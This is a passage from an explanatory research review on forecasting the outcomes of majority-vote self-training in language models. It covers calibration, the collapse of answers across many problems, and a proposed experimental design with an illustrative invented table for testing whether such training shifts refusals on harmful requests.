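The forecasts were better than the logistic model's for all three language models, even though only the logistic model was trained on the outcomes. For the two smaller language models, the logistic model did little better than chance. The researchers scored only runs in which the leading answer had between a 1% and a 99% chance of losing. In these runs, a language model's initial preferences are a weak guide to the outcome unless the forecaster also knows how the answers are connected.

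The calibration slope is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too bold, so events forecast at 90% happen less often than that, and a slope above 1 means the forecasts are too cautious. The forecasts were somewhat too bold for the smaller models and too cautious for the largest. The researchers had set a target range of 0.8 to 1.25 but couldn't establish that any of the three slopes lay within it, so they don't claim that the probabilities are calibrated. The simple law had a slope of 0.08, so its probabilities were almost useless.

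The forecasts also captured how runner-up answers overtake leading ones less often when each step uses more votes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions where the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right, the right answer overtook the wrong one in 19% of runs with four votes per step and 12% with 32, close to the forecasts of 18.5% and 11%.

The corrected formula did nearly as well as the simulations and took about a quarter of a second per run. It assumes that one of the two leading letters will win, and a check before training flags runs where that may not hold. In the flagged runs with three or more close letters, a letter from outside the top two won 31% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and training method.

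### When many questions train together

Majority-vote training normally covers many questions at once, so Hwang and colleagues also trained sets of 2 to 64 questions together. A question's own votes accounted for 80% of the push on the gap between its leading answers in sets of two, but only 8% in sets of 64.

In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. The forecast that included the connections between questions was 67%. Its Brier score for sets of 16 and 64 was 0.083, compared with about 0.169 for a forecast that treated each question separately. A developer who checks the majority on each prompt could therefore correctly identify what each vote rewards but still mispredict where many of the prompts end up.

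*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies an extreme result of these connections, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem. In earlier experiments, majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Ding explains this as a race between two processes. The model settles on a separate majority answer for each problem, while any part of the model that affects all the answers at once pushes them in the same direction.

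Suppose a model leans toward yes on half the problems and toward no on the other half, and a few chance votes tilt it slightly toward yes overall. On undecided problems, this tilt produces more yes votes, which increase the tilt. With three votes per step, the tilt keeps growing as long as the probability of yes on each problem is between about 21% and 79%. Adding problems makes the model settle on each answer more slowly, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. It doesn't slow the growth of the shared tilt, so the tilt has more time to dominate before the answers settle.

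In Ding's simplified model, this happens above a critical number of problems:

N ≈ 2.64 / (λ² × G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared connection, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If each problem starts with a 62–38 split, G is 0.514, so with λ = 0.1 the formula gives a threshold of about 514 problems. The threshold in simulations was 536. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter.

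The same vote could therefore amplify the model's leaning on each prompt when there are few prompts, but pull its leanings on all of them to the same side when there are many. If refusals on different prompts are strongly linked, a forecast for safety training would depend on the number of prompts as well as the model's disposition on each.

Ding also tried to forecast collapse in a small neural network that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Across 924 training runs, removing the shared connection prevented collapse in all 168 cases, while adding a strong one caused it in 335 of 336. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the forecasts themselves were mediocre:

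- Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, the forecast ranked them correctly 87% of the time.
- Its Brier score was 0.235, better than the 0.289 for always predicting collapse, but worse than the 0.205 for giving every run the average collapse rate.
- It called 71% of the combinations of network and training-set size correctly, while always predicting collapse would have called 73%.

Nearly all the errors were networks that collapsed when they were forecast to stay stable. One reason is that Ding measured the connections only at the start, and in some networks they changed greatly within a few passes through the data. Hwang and colleagues trained small add-ons to large models, whose connections changed little until the outcome was settled, which may be why their forecasts were more accurate.

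### A test for safety behaviour

These experiments don't show that anyone can forecast a change in safety. Hwang and colleagues tested single-letter answers to exam questions, not refusals or free text, and Ding tested yes-or-no answers from a tiny network. A refusal can take thousands of forms, and its probability depends on every word. A direct test is feasible and could go as follows.

Before training, researchers can sample 128 answers to each of 200 harmful requests, at the temperature the loop will use. They can use half of the answers to choose prompts and the other half as the baseline, so that regression to the mean doesn't look like an effect. They can set aside another 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that the model won't train on, to measure carry-over and detect collapse.

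Researchers should forecast the compliance rate after training for each prompt, with a separate set of forecasts for each predictor in the earlier table. They should record these forecasts in a file and publish a hash of it before the first run. The most informative prompts are those on which the predictors disagree.

One test would vary the starting disposition and hold the loop fixed. It would use four versions of one model that comply with about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the requests, all trained on the same prompts with the same number of votes, step size and labelling rule. A classifier can sort answers into refusals and compliance for the vote, as long as it doesn't favour either side, and a different classifier should score the results. Implanted leanings may be less durable than native ones, so the test should also include unmodified models that differ in how often they refuse.

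Two control loops would help interpret the main loop's result. The first rewards the same number of answers as the main loop but chooses them at random, which measures how much behaviour changes when the reward carries no information. In the second, an outside judge rewards refusals. If this barely changes the model, the training is too weak, and a result of "no change" in the main loop is little evidence that self-feedback has no effect.

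Running each combination of the four versions and three loops with five random seeds gives 60 runs. Prompts in the same run share weights, so 200 prompts don't count as 200 independent results. Margins of error should be based on the variation between whole runs.

**A forecast can be scored against two simple baselines.** "No change" predicts that each prompt will keep its starting compliance rate, and "always safer" predicts 0% for every prompt. The invented results below cover three prompts in two versions of a model. The last three columns give the squared error of each prediction, with rates written as fractions, so predicting 10% when the result is 0% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01.

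| Version and prompt | Before | Forecast | After | Forecast error | "No change" error | "Always safer" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe, 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mostly safe, 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mostly safe, 3 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Mostly harmful, 1 | 55% | 60% | 0% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mostly harmful, 2 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
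| Mostly harmful, 3 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.06** | **0.11** | **0.33** |

The forecast has the lowest average error only because the test includes the mostly harmful version. On the mostly safe version alone, always predicting "safer" would have beaten it with a perfect score. Khattar and colleagues' data have this weakness, since few of their models started out mostly harmful.

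The fourth row shows the value of admitting uncertainty. The prompt was close to a tie and moved in the opposite direction from the forecast, giving an error of 0.36. A forecast of 100% would have given an error of 1.00 and raised the average error to 0.17, which is worse than predicting no change.
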